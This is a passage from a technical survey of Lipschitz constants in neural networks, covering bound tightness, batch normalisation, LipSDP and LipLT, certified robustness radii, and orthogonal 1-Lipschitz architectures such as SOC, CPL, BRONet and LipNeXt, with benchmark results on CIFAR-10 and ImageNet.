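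Activations and biases widen the gap between the product bound and the true Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training* (Kuang, Xu et al., 2026) gives the example $\text{ReLU}(-1000\,\text{ReLU}(1000x))$. The inner ReLU is never negative, so the outer ReLU's input is never positive and the output is always 0. The true constant is therefore 0, but the product bound is a million.

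Their example for biases has one input and $d$ hidden ReLU units. All incoming weights are 1, and the outgoing weights alternate between −1 and 1. With 100 units, each of the two weight vectors has length 10, so the product bound is 100. If the biases are 1, 2, 3 and so on, neighbouring units cancel almost everywhere and the true Lipschitz constant is 1. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the units with bias 1 are active when the input lies between −1 and 1. Their outgoing weights all have the same sign, so the constant is 50. Because the two networks have identical weights, any valid upper bound computed from the weights alone must be at least 50 for both.

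The product bound can differ even between networks that compute the same function. For example, dividing a hidden ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 1,000 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 1,000 leaves the function unchanged but can raise the bound almost a thousandfold.

### Making the bound tight by training

Kuang and colleagues accept that the product bound is useless for an arbitrary network. They argue that training can remove the looseness if the loss includes the bound itself:

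$$\text{loss} + \lambda \prod_{\ell} \|W^\ell\|_2$$

The argument starts from a network of square linear layers whose product is the identity, like $A$ and $B$ above. With two layers, each matrix is the inverse of the other, so the product bound equals the largest singular value of $B$ divided by its smallest, here 2/0.5 = 4. The optimiser can therefore lower the bound without changing the function by making the singular values more equal. Kuang and colleagues prove that, for any number of layers, the bound reaches the true constant of 1 exactly when all the singular values within each matrix are equal. The penalty pushes down only the largest singular value of each matrix, so the smaller ones can rise towards it.

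They tested the idea on MNIST digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 128 units, each feeding a sine and a cosine. To see how loose the bound was, they searched for pairs of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. Any such ratio is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

| Penalty | Product bound | Lower bound found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 187.32 | 58.99 | 3.18 |
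| Squared weights | 35.97 | 18.10 | 1.99 |
| Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm penalty | 11.19 | 9.21 | 1.22 |
| Product of spectral norms | 5.69 | 5.18 | 1.10 |

The penalised network's true constant therefore lies between 5.18 and 5.69, at most a tenth of the unpenalised network's, and its test error was slightly lower (1.41% against 1.70%). In each matrix, the singular values moved towards the largest one, as the linear argument predicts. The special activation was not essential, since the ratio was 1.08 with ReLU and 1.02 with the absolute value.

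However, the theorem covers only linear layers, and it locates the minimum of the bound without showing that training reaches it. For nonlinear networks, the evidence comes only from fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers, trained on MNIST and on a dataset of 150 iris flowers. Looseness compounds with depth, so it is easiest to remove in shallow networks like these. None of them had convolutions, residual connections or batch normalisation. When distance was measured instead by the largest change in any pixel, the ratio after training was about 3.3, and when it was measured by the sum of all changes, the ratio was about 2.2. A weak search for lower bounds may partly explain these ratios.

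It is also unclear how far the result carries over to normalisation, which fixes the product instead of penalising it. A similar effect is plausible, because training under fixed norms can increase margins by raising the smaller singular values and aligning successive layers. Kuang and colleagues trained a network with hard limits on its layer norms, but they report its accuracy and error under attack, not tightness.

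### Parts that layer normalisation leaves out

Normalising the weight matrices does not bound the operations between them. A residual block $x + g(x)$, for example, can stretch distances by up to $1 + c$ if its branch $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of $c$. If the branch contains several layers, $c$ is the product of their constants. Ten blocks with $c = 0.5$ have a bound of 57.7, the same as ten plain layers of norm 1.5. Strict normalisation to 1 gives $c = 1$, so ten blocks have a bound of 1,024 rather than 1.

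Pooling layers have no weights, but they still contribute a factor to the bound. Max pooling over separate windows has a factor of 1, since the maximum of a window cannot change by more than the largest change inside it. The factor can be larger when windows overlap, because one pixel can be the maximum of several windows. With 3×3 windows moved two pixels at a time, a pixel can be the maximum of four windows, so a change in it can produce four equal changes in the output, and the factor is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Averaging over separate windows of $k$ values has a factor of $1/\sqrt{k}$, which lowers the bound. For example, global averaging over an 8×8 feature map has a factor of 1/8.

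A final layer without normalisation contributes its full norm to the network's bound. If every other layer has a constant of 1 and the final matrix has a norm of 100, the bound is 100, and training can produce large scores by enlarging that matrix. But a classifier's decision depends on differences between scores, which can be much less sensitive to the input than the scores themselves. Suppose the final matrix has rows (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) for two classes. Its norm is 1.41, and the difference between two scores can change by up to $\sqrt{2}$ times the change in the score vector, so the bound on the difference has a factor of 2. Subtracting the rows first gives (0, 0.2), which has a norm of 0.2. For this reason, Fazlyab and colleagues bound the score difference for each pair of classes directly.

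Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product self-attention, the central layer of transformers, is not globally Lipschitz, so it has no finite factor. The layer replaces each token, a vector that represents a piece of the input, with a weighted average of all tokens, and the averaging weights depend on products of tokens. Suppose there are three tokens, the single numbers 0, $a$ and $-a$, and every weight matrix is the number 1. The first token's output is the average of the three, which is 0. If that token moves slightly away from 0, the averaging weights shift towards $a$ or $-a$, and the output moves $(1 + 2a^2)/3$ times as far. This factor is 1 for $a = 1$, 67 for $a = 10$ and 6,667 for $a = 100$. Normalising the weight matrices does not reduce it, because they already have a spectral norm of 1. A finite bound requires a limit on the size of the tokens or a different form of attention.

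| Component | Factor to count |
|---|---|
| Normalised dense or convolutional layer | $c$, if the norm estimate is valid |
| ReLU | 1 |
| Residual block | 1 plus the branch's constant |
| Max pooling | 1 for separate windows, 2 for 3×3 windows with stride 2 |
| Average pooling, separate windows of $k$ values | $1/\sqrt{k}$ |
| Final layer | Its own norm, or the norm of a difference of rows |
| Dot-product self-attention | None that holds for all inputs |

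The bound must also include preprocessing. For example, a network might divide pixel values by a standard deviation of 0.25 (a factor of 4), apply one convolution of norm 1 and eight residual blocks with $c = 0.5$ (25.6), average over an 8×8 map (1/8) and end in a matrix of norm 10. The bound for the network is then about 128, even though every convolution is within its limit.

### Batch normalisation

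Batch normalisation rescales each feature to a standard mean and variance and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and variance come from the current batch of examples. At inference, software normally uses averages stored during training, so the layer is a fixed rescaling. For a channel with stored variance $v$ and learned scale $s$, the factor is

$$\frac{|s|}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}}$$

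where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest of these factors over all channels. With $s = 1$ and $v = 0.01$ it is about 10, which turns a convolution of norm 1 into a pair with a bound of 10.

Batch normalisation can completely undo spectral normalisation. Dividing a convolution's weights by 5 also divides the standard deviation of its outputs by 5, and a batch normalisation layer directly after it scales the outputs back up. Apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$, the two layers together compute the same function as before. The quantity to limit is the norm of the merged layer, in which each output channel's weights are multiplied by that channel's batch normalisation factor. Merging also gives a tighter bound than multiplying the two layers' norms. If a layer's matrix is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.1, and the batch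 normalisation factors are 1 and 10, the merged matrix is the identity, with norm 1, while the product of the two norms is 10.

With batch statistics, the layer is no longer a fixed map. Each output depends on every example in the batch, so the input to consider is the whole batch, a matrix $X$ with one row per example and one column per feature. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, study networks in which each layer multiplies $X$ by a weight matrix and rescales every column to length 1. They prove that for any width $k \ge 2$, with batches of $k$ examples, there are positive constants $C$ and $\gamma$ such that for every depth $m$ some choice of orthogonal weight matrices gives

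$$\text{Lip}(F_m) \ge C e^{\gamma m}$$

where $F_m$ is the map from input batch to output batch. Orthogonal matrices preserve all distances, so the product of the spectral norms is 1 at every depth. The growth comes entirely from the normalisation.

The proof compares a batch whose features are almost redundant with a nearby batch whose features are exactly redundant, so its matrix has lower rank. For instance, with two examples and two features, each feature is a column of two numbers, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. In one batch, the two arrows have length 1 and are 1° apart. In the other, both arrows have length 1 and lie along the line midway between them. The batches are 0.012 apart. Each layer rotates the features by 40°, replacing columns $a$ and $b$ with $0.77a + 0.64b$ and $0.77b - 0.64a$, and then rescales each new column to length 1. The second combination cancels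 most of what the two columns have in common, and rescaling magnifies what is left, including their difference. The angle in the first batch grows from 1° to 5.7°, then 30°, then 73°. In the other batch, the arrows remain identical because neither rotation nor rescaling can create a new direction. After three layers, the batches are 1.44 apart, about 116 times the original distance.

The general proof uses rotations chosen so that each normalisation makes the singular values more even by at least a fixed proportion. After $m$ layers, the smallest singular value of the first batch exceeds a constant that does not depend on depth. Any matrix of lower rank is at least that far from it, so the outputs are well separated even if the inputs were exponentially close. Soleymani and colleagues also attach a linear classifier to such a network and show that an exponentially small change to the batch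 can flip a decision that had a constant margin.

The theorem describes a worst case with specially chosen weights. In a numerical test by Soleymani and colleagues with two features, the constructed pairs separated exponentially with depth, but for random nearby pairs even the 95th percentile of the stretch stayed almost flat. The idealised layer is also steeper than real ones because it omits $\varepsilon$. In the example, a rotation closer to 45° would shrink the second column almost to zero before rescaling, so without $\varepsilon$ even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the division can magnify by a factor of at most about 316 per layer. Soleymani and colleagues extend the theorem to layers that subtract the mean and to ReLU, but the ReLU version adds 2 to every normalised value, which keeps every unit active, so the ReLU has no effect.

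Their experiments on images support the mechanism only loosely. They added noise of equal strength but different structure to images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Networks with batch normalisation were much more robust to noise that changed only an image's singular values than to independent noise in every pixel. On the first two datasets, they also tended to lose accuracy more abruptly than matching networks without batch normalisation. However, these experiments concern the rank of a single image, treated as a matrix of pixels, while the theorem concerns the rank of a batch of examples. Adding the same random offsets to every row or every column also reduced accuracy considerably, although it often left measures of the image's rank unchanged or lowered them. Moving an image out of its original directions may matter, but an increase in rank does not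 explain the whole pattern.

None of this shows that the product bound would miss exponential growth at inference. With stored statistics, the linear network in the theorem becomes a single fixed matrix, and its Lipschitz constant is at most the product of the weight norms and the batch normalisation factors. That product can still be large. If the example's first layer stored its column lengths from the 1° batch, it would multiply the second feature by about 8 for every later input, but the product would include this factor. Soleymani and colleagues do not analyse this case or state which statistics their image experiments used. A bound for a deployed network should use the stored values, and it no longer applies if the network returns to batch statistics.

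### Bracketing the true constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard in general, so in practice researchers look for lower and upper bounds that are close together.

The partial derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs form a matrix, the Jacobian, whose spectral norm is the steepest slope at a given input. This slope can't exceed the network's global Lipschitz constant, so it gives a lower bound. Power iteration can estimate this norm too, using automatic differentiation to compute products with the Jacobian and its transpose. Test images alone may miss the steepest region, so a better search also moves the input in the direction that increases the slope, from many starting points. Kuang and colleagues instead searched for the pair of inputs with the largest ratio of output distance to input distance. They started from pairs of training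 examples, reasoning that the network's output has to change most between examples it must tell apart, and kept the largest ratio from twenty runs.

The product is the cheapest upper bound. Semidefinite programmes, optimisation problems in which a matrix must have no positive (or no negative) eigenvalues, give tighter ones. The best known is LipSDP, from 2019. It uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. If a hidden unit's input changes by $\Delta y_i$ and its output by $\Delta\phi_i$, then $\Delta\phi_i(\Delta y_i - \Delta\phi_i)$ is never negative. For one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$ and for weights $t_i \ge 0$ such that every possible change satisfies

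$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|_2^2 - \|\Delta h\|_2^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta\phi_i(\Delta y_i - \Delta\phi_i)$$

where $\Delta x$ and $\Delta h$ are the changes in the network's input and output. The right side is never negative, so $\sqrt{\rho}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The cost rises steeply with network size, and Fazlyab and colleagues describe such methods as restricted to small models. LipSDP also ignores biases, so it cannot return less than 50 for the 100-unit network whose true constant is 1.

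LipLT, which Fazlyab and colleagues introduced, is a compromise between the two. It splits ReLU into a linear half and a remainder, $\text{ReLU}(y) = y/2 + |y|/2$. The linear halves of successive layers multiply out to ordinary matrices, whose norms reflect any cancellation between layers. Only the remainders need the product rule, and each has a slope of at most 1/2. For matrices $A$ and $B$ with a ReLU between them, the bound is

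$$\tfrac12\|BA\|_2 + \tfrac12\|B\|_2\|A\|_2$$

This bound never exceeds the product. For $L$ layers it requires on the order of $L^2$ matrix norms instead of $L$, although much of the computation can run in parallel.

The matrices from the start of this section, now with a ReLU between them, show how far the methods can differ. The matrices are diagonal with non-negative entries, so the network computes $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

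| Method | Result | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at (1, 1) | At least 1 | The Jacobian is the identity |
| LipSDP | At most 1 | $\rho = 1$ with $t = (0.25, 4)$ |
| LipLT | At most 2.5 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 |
| Product | At most 4 | 2 × 2 |

LipLT can give the exact Lipschitz constant of a residual block. For example, the block $x - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x)$ equals $-|x|$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the sum rule gives 1 + 2 = 3. LipLT splits the ReLU into a linear part and a remainder, so the two linear terms cancel and the bound is exactly 1.

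The gap between upper bounds is much larger for trained convolutional networks than in this small case. The table gives the average bounds that Fazlyab and colleagues computed for the difference between two class scores. For the first two columns, they multiplied a bound for the whole score vector by $\sqrt{2}$, while for the last they treated each pair of classes separately.

| Dataset | Product | LipLT | LipLT, each pair separately |
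|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,759.63 | 419.83 | 64.10 |
| CIFAR-10 | 139.75 | 23.43 | 11.26 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057.00 | 60.37 | 9.46 |

For MNIST, LipLT and the pairwise treatment together lower the bound by a factor of 43. The comparison favours LipLT because the training loss for these networks included the LipLT bounds, so the optimiser could reduce the loss by tightening them. All the figures are upper bounds, so the true constants could be much lower.

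A proof of robustness needs the upper bound, because even a thorough search for steep gradients gives only a lower bound. The lower bound can still expose mistakes in the upper one, since a slope above the claimed constant at any input means the calculation has left out a factor or underestimated a norm.

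## Certifying robustness from a Lipschitz bound

An upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant limits how much a perturbation of a given size can change its scores. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the second highest. Together, the bound and the margin give a certified radius around an input, within which no perturbation can change the prediction.

### From margin to radius

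Suppose that a network assigns the input $x$ to class $t$ and that its score vector $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $L$. A perturbation $\delta$ moves the score vector by some $d$ of length at most $L\|\delta\|_2$, so the lead of class $t$ over another class $k$ changes by $d_t - d_k$. For a given length, $d$ does the most damage if it lowers one score and raises the other by the same amount. Each score then moves by $\|d\|_2/\sqrt2$, and the lead shrinks by $\sqrt2\,\|d\|_2$. In every case, therefore,

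$$f_t(x+\delta) - f_k(x+\delta) \;\ge\; f_t(x) - f_k(x) - \sqrt2\,L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The smallest lead over any other class is the margin $M(x)$, so the prediction stays the same for every perturbation with

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{M(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proved this result in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018). With $L = 1$, a margin of 0.5 gives a radius of 0.354. Ten plain layers of norm 1.5 have a Lipschitz bound of 57.7, which reduces the radius for the same margin to 0.006.

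Papers on CIFAR-10 usually report results at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141, with colour values scaled to between 0 and 1. A network with $L = 1$ needs a margin of 0.2 to certify this radius. A perturbation of this length can change a single colour value by 36 of the 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values in an image by 0.65 levels each.

When the network is in use, the true class of an input is unknown, so the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. The certificate then guarantees that the prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. For example, suppose four test images have margins of 0.7, 0.3, 0.15 and −0.2 relative to the true class, with $L = 1$. The first three have certified radii of 0.495, 0.212 and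 0.106, and the network misclassifies the fourth. Clean accuracy is 75%, and certified accuracy is 50% at 36/255 and 25% at 72/255.

The factor $\sqrt2$ allows for the worst pair of classes. With a separate bound $L_{tk}$ on each score difference, as Fazlyab and colleagues compute, the radius is

$$\min_{k \ne t} \frac{f_t(x) - f_k(x)}{L_{tk}}$$

Suppose the predicted class's score exceeds class A's by 0.5 and class B's by 0.8, and the Lipschitz bounds on these differences are 0.5 and 2. Dividing each difference by its bound gives 1 and 0.4, so the certified radius is the smaller value, 0.4. Class B determines the radius even though class A has the higher score. A single bound for all pairs would have to be at least 2 and would certify a radius of no more than 0.5/2 = 0.25.

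### The scale of the scores

Rescaling the scores multiplies the margin and the Lipschitz constant by the same factor, so the radius doesn't change. If both are ten times as large, the radius in the first example is still 5/(√2 × 10) = 0.354. A network with a higher constant can also have larger radii. For example, with $L = 10$ and a typical margin of 3, the typical radius is 0.212, three times that of a network with $L = 1$ and a typical margin of 0.1. A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness either. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, rewards large score margins, but the decision boundary can still be close to the data if the scores change rapidly near the boundary.

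Because the scale cancels, researchers usually fix $L$ at 1, which gives a 1-Lipschitz network. This doesn't rule out any classifier, because dividing the outputs of a network with constant $K$ by $K$ makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The scale does still affect the training loss.

Tsuzuku and colleagues computed certified radii for an ordinary small convolutional network on 28×28 images. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the perturbations that an attack found had a median length of 0.97. Most of the gap came from the looseness of the Lipschitz bound, which was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using local slopes instead of the global one would have gained only a further 13%.

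Their training method closes most of this gap. Before computing the loss, it adds $\sqrt2\,cL$ to every score except the correct one, where $c$ is the desired radius. With $c = 0.5$ and $L = 1$, a rival score of 1.6 becomes 2.31, which exceeds a correct score of 2.0. The loss then treats the image as misclassified until the correct score leads by more than 0.71 in the original scores. Enlarging all the scores does not help, because $L$ and the added amount grow with them. With this training, the median certified radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the median perturbation that had fooled the ordinary network. The bound was only 1.42 times the steepest slope found.

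These radii are Euclidean, so they cover only small changes per pixel when an attacker may change every pixel. A perturbation of length 1.02 spread equally over all 784 pixels changes each by only 0.036. Kolter and Wong had certified changes of 0.1 per pixel for more than 94% of examples with the same network, using much more computation.

Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median radius of just over 0.029 for a 16-layer residual network trained on photographs of house numbers, while clean accuracy fell from about 98.3% to 96.4%. They could not certify comparable radii for networks trained with weight decay, Parseval training or Yoshida and Miyato's spectral norm penalty. They attribute this to batch normalisation, which cancelled the limits on the weights, and to the fact that none of the three methods enlarges the margins.

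### Why plain normalisation leaves margins small

Removing batch normalisation and setting every layer's norm to 1 solves the first problem by making the Lipschitz bound 1. But the margins of a spectrally normalised ReLU network are usually small.

The distance between classes limits the margins. If two inputs from different classes are a distance $D$ apart and $L = 1$, the difference between the two class scores can change by at most $\sqrt2\,D$ from one input to the other. Since this difference is positive at one input and negative at the other, the two certified radii add up to at most $D$. They add up to exactly $D$ only if the score difference changes at the maximum rate all the way between the inputs.

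Layers of norm 1 can shorten the gradient of a score difference as it passes backwards through the network, but they can never lengthen it. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1/3 shortens the gradient unless it points exactly along the leading singular direction. ReLU then removes the gradient's components at inactive units. If the gradient is spread evenly across units and half of them are inactive, each ReLU shortens it by a factor of $\sqrt2$, and ten ReLUs shorten it by a factor of 32. If margins shrink in proportion, a margin that could have been 0.5 becomes about 0.016.

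Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, proved a severe restriction on single-output networks whose weight matrices have norms of at most 1 and whose activation acts on each unit separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. If such a network's gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The proof works backwards from the output. For the gradient to keep its full length, every unit with a non-zero outgoing weight must have an activation slope of 1, so the last activation does nothing and the last two matrices merge into one. The same argument then applies to the layer before.

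Spectral normalisation can leave a network with a smaller slope than its Lipschitz bound permits. For example, a network can compute the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (1, 1). Both weight vectors have length $\sqrt2$. Normalising each to length 1 leaves a network that computes $|x|/2$, which has half the slope that the bound of 1 permits.

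Spectral normalisation allows all the singular values of a layer to equal 1, but Anil and colleagues report that they rarely do in practice. One of their experiments separates the effect of the weights from that of the activation. They trained small 1-Lipschitz networks to maximise the difference between the average output on real images and the average output on generated ones. A larger difference means the network uses more of its permitted slope. MaxMin, the alternative to ReLU in the table, sorts pairs of numbers.

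| Weights | Activation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | ReLU | 0.95 | 1.12 |
| Spectral normalisation | MaxMin | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| All singular values 1 | ReLU | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| All singular values 1 | MaxMin | 2.16 | 2.08 |

Either change alone helps, and both together roughly double the difference. The networks had only three fully connected layers, and the task is not classification, but the difference behaves like a margin because it is the gap in output that a network can produce between two groups of images without exceeding its bound.

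### Orthogonal layers and sorting activations

An orthogonal matrix has only singular values of 1, so it preserves every distance and the length of every gradient. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every distance, because it has to erase some directions, but it can still preserve the length of every gradient that passes backwards through it. Anil and colleagues showed that if a norm-constrained network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can set all the singular values of its matrices to 1 without changing the function.

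To obtain such matrices they used Björck orthonormalisation, which repeats the update

$$W \leftarrow \tfrac12\,W\,(3I - W^\top W)$$

Each round changes a singular value $s$ to $s(3-s^2)/2$. A value of 1 does not change, while 1/3 rises to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999 over five rounds. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds per training step and at least 15 at the end of training. A single round is the same as the Parseval correction with $\beta = 0.5$, but Parseval training typically uses a $\beta$ of about 0.0003, so its matrices can remain far from orthogonal.

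Other methods build an orthogonal matrix directly from unconstrained numbers. The Cayley transform starts from a skew-symmetric matrix $A$, one whose transpose is $-A$, and computes $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$. For example,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{gives}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is a rotation by 53 degrees. For a convolution, making the flattened kernel orthogonal is not enough, because patches overlap. The Cayley method instead applies the transform to the small matrix at each frequency of the Fourier transform.

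GroupSort, an activation function used in place of ReLU, divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts the numbers within each. With groups of two, it is called MaxMin and turns (2, 5) into (5, 2). It leaves (−1, −5) unchanged, whereas ReLU would turn this pair into (0, 0). Sorting only rearranges numbers, so the gradient keeps its length. Two layers of norm 1 with MaxMin between them can compute the absolute value exactly. The first layer produces $(x, -x)/\sqrt2$, MaxMin sorts this into $(|x|, -|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second layer, with weights $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, outputs $|x|$.

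Because MaxMin sorts its inputs, it can still give different inputs the same output, as it does for (2, 5) and (5, 2). It therefore doesn't provide the lower bound on distances between outputs that uncertainty estimation needs.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function when the constraint applies to a matrix norm other than the spectral norm, but they left the spectral norm case open. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves universal approximation for a class of 1-Lipschitz residual networks.

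### Seven layers under equal budgets

By 2024 there were many 1-Lipschitz layers, but their developers had tested them with different architectures and training times. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) tested seven of these layers with the same architecture, loss and optimiser. The networks used MaxMin and no batch normalisation, and came in four sizes, from 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. Each training run was limited to 2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 processor. For every combination of layer, size and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random settings of learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the best certified accuracy on held-out training images.

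The table shows CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, after 24 hours of training, for the model size with the highest certified accuracy. Training time is relative to that of an ordinary convolution.

| Layer | Principle | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | Time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Exponential of a skew-symmetric convolution | 76.9 | 66.3 | About 3 times |
| CPL | Residual step scaled by the spectral norm | 76.8 | 65.2 | Slightly longer |
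| LOT | Inverse matrix square root at each frequency | 76.6 | 64.6 | Much longer |
| SLL | CPL with the scaling rule of AOL | 75.3 | 62.8 | Similar for small models |
| AOL | Rescaling that bounds the norm | 73.7 | 61.5 | Similar for small models |
| BCOP | Kernel assembled from orthogonal matrices | 74.6 | 61.5 | Much longer |
| Cayley | Cayley transform at each frequency | 74.2 | 61.1 | Much longer |

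The best method varied by dataset. SOC also led on CIFAR-100, with 34.9% certified accuracy, while LOT led on Tiny ImageNet with 21.9%, and CPL led on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten classes, with 82.4%. LOT's largest model did not fit into 80 GB of memory. Medium-sized models usually did better than the largest ones, which completed fewer epochs in the same time. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall because it was accurate and needed little compute, and SOC where compute is plentiful.

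CPL is a close relative of spectral normalisation. It computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\sigma(W)^2}\,W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

and power iteration supplies $\sigma(W)$. At a given input, ReLU multiplies each unit by 0 or 1, so $W^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx+b)$ has a slope matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and $\sigma(W)^2$. The whole layer's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, and it cannot stretch any distance. An estimate of $\sigma(W)$ that is 1% too low would raise the limit to about 1.04. The layer thus uses the spectral norm to scale a correction to its input, and wherever the correction is zero the input passes through unchanged. Prach and colleagues found that layers with such a skip connection (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than the rest.

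They also found no evidence of vanishing gradients in the layers that can shrink distances (AOL, CPL and SLL). This does not contradict the analysis of plain normalisation, which was not among the seven methods. All the networks they studied used a sorting activation, and two of these three layers have skip connections. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) add that experiments show AOL, CPL and SLL becoming nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

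### Where the gains of 2025 and 2026 came from

Two later architectures reached much higher certified accuracy. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced BRONet, whose layers have the form

$$W = I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

This matrix reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of $V$'s columns and keeps the rest. With a single column $V = (1, 1)$, it sends (1, 1) to (−1, −1) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The formula gives an orthogonal matrix without iteration. SOC truncates an infinite series, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this can push the norm of its layers above 1. A single block reflector cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, so the network stacks several.

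LipNeXt uses no convolutions. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. For example, if the kernel has two entries $a$ and $b$, the squared length of the output contains the term $2ab\sum_i x_i x_{i+1}$, which depends on the image unless $a$ or $b$ is zero. A distance-preserving convolution of this kind can therefore only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. LipNeXt instead shifts some channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices. The optimiser multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every step, which keeps it nearly orthogonal without a separate orthogonalisation in the forward pass.

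The table gives their main results in per cent and compares them with the earlier LiResNet. LiResNet estimates its layer norms by power iteration and penalises their product in the loss. The extra images are synthetic training examples generated by diffusion models.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83 million | None | 81.0 | 69.8 |
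| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | None | 81.6 | 70.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | None | 81.5 | 71.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | None | 85.0 | 73.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 4 million | 87.2 | 78.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512 million | 4 million | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98 million | None | 47.3 | 35.3 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | None | 49.3 | 37.6 |
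| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 2 million | 52.3 | 40.7 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1 billion | None | 55.9 | 40.3 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | None | 57.0 | 41.2 |

Extra data helped most on CIFAR-10, where it raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 points and LiResNet's by 8.3 points, to 78.1%. On ImageNet, which has far more real training images, BRONet gained 3.1 points.

The choice of layer mattered much less. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained each version with the same loss and extra data. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 ranged from 76.4% for LOT, which memory limited to two layers instead of twelve, to 78.3% for block reflectors. LiResNet's own layers, ordinary convolutions with penalised spectral norms, reached 78.1%. With 10,000 test images, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.4 points, so the test does not show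 that orthogonal layers beat convolutions with well-regularised spectral norms. Orthogonal layers do not need their norms estimated, an advantage that the test does not measure.

The loss function contributed about as much as the layer on CIFAR-10 and more on ImageNet. Lai and colleagues' logit annealing loss subtracts a fixed offset from the correct class's score, then multiplies each example's cross-entropy by $(1-p)^\beta$, where $p$ is the resulting probability of the correct class. Images that already have a large margin soon add almost nothing to the loss, so training concentrates on the others. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss raised the median certified radius on CIFAR-100 from 0.258 to 0.284. On ImageNet, adding the loss to LiResNet raised certified accuracy by 1.3 points. Changing the pooling layer then added 0.5 points, and block reflectors added another 0.5.

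LipNeXt's gains came mostly from size. With 64 million parameters, it beat the slightly larger BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10, and growing to 256 million parameters added another 2.0 points. But the larger model did worse at larger radii, with certified accuracy falling from 45.9% to 43.3% at a radius of 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. With the extra images, growing from 256 to 512 million parameters improved certified accuracy at every radius.

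The effect of size is clearer on ImageNet. On a subset of 400 classes and at a radius of 1, certified accuracy rose from 22.9% to 30.0% when Hu and colleagues widened the layers fourfold, which multiplies the parameters by about sixteen. Depth helped only up to a point, with 26.9% at 64 layers and 26.8% at 128. The design matters here mainly because it makes networks of this size practical to train. The network with a billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per epoch on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for BRONet, which has less than a tenth as many parameters. The largest LipNeXt still leads BRONet trained with extra data by only 0.5 points on the full ImageNet at a radius of 36/255.

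At a radius of 1 on the full dataset, the largest LipNeXt reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% clean accuracy. LiResNet reached 14.2% certified and 18.8% clean accuracy, but with about one fortieth of the parameters. This radius is the usual test for randomised smoothing, an alternative that classifies many noisy copies of an input and gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Prach and colleagues say that smoothing with an additional denoising step can achieve state-of-the-art robustness, but it can need up to 100,000 evaluations per image, while a Lipschitz certificate needs a single pass through the network.

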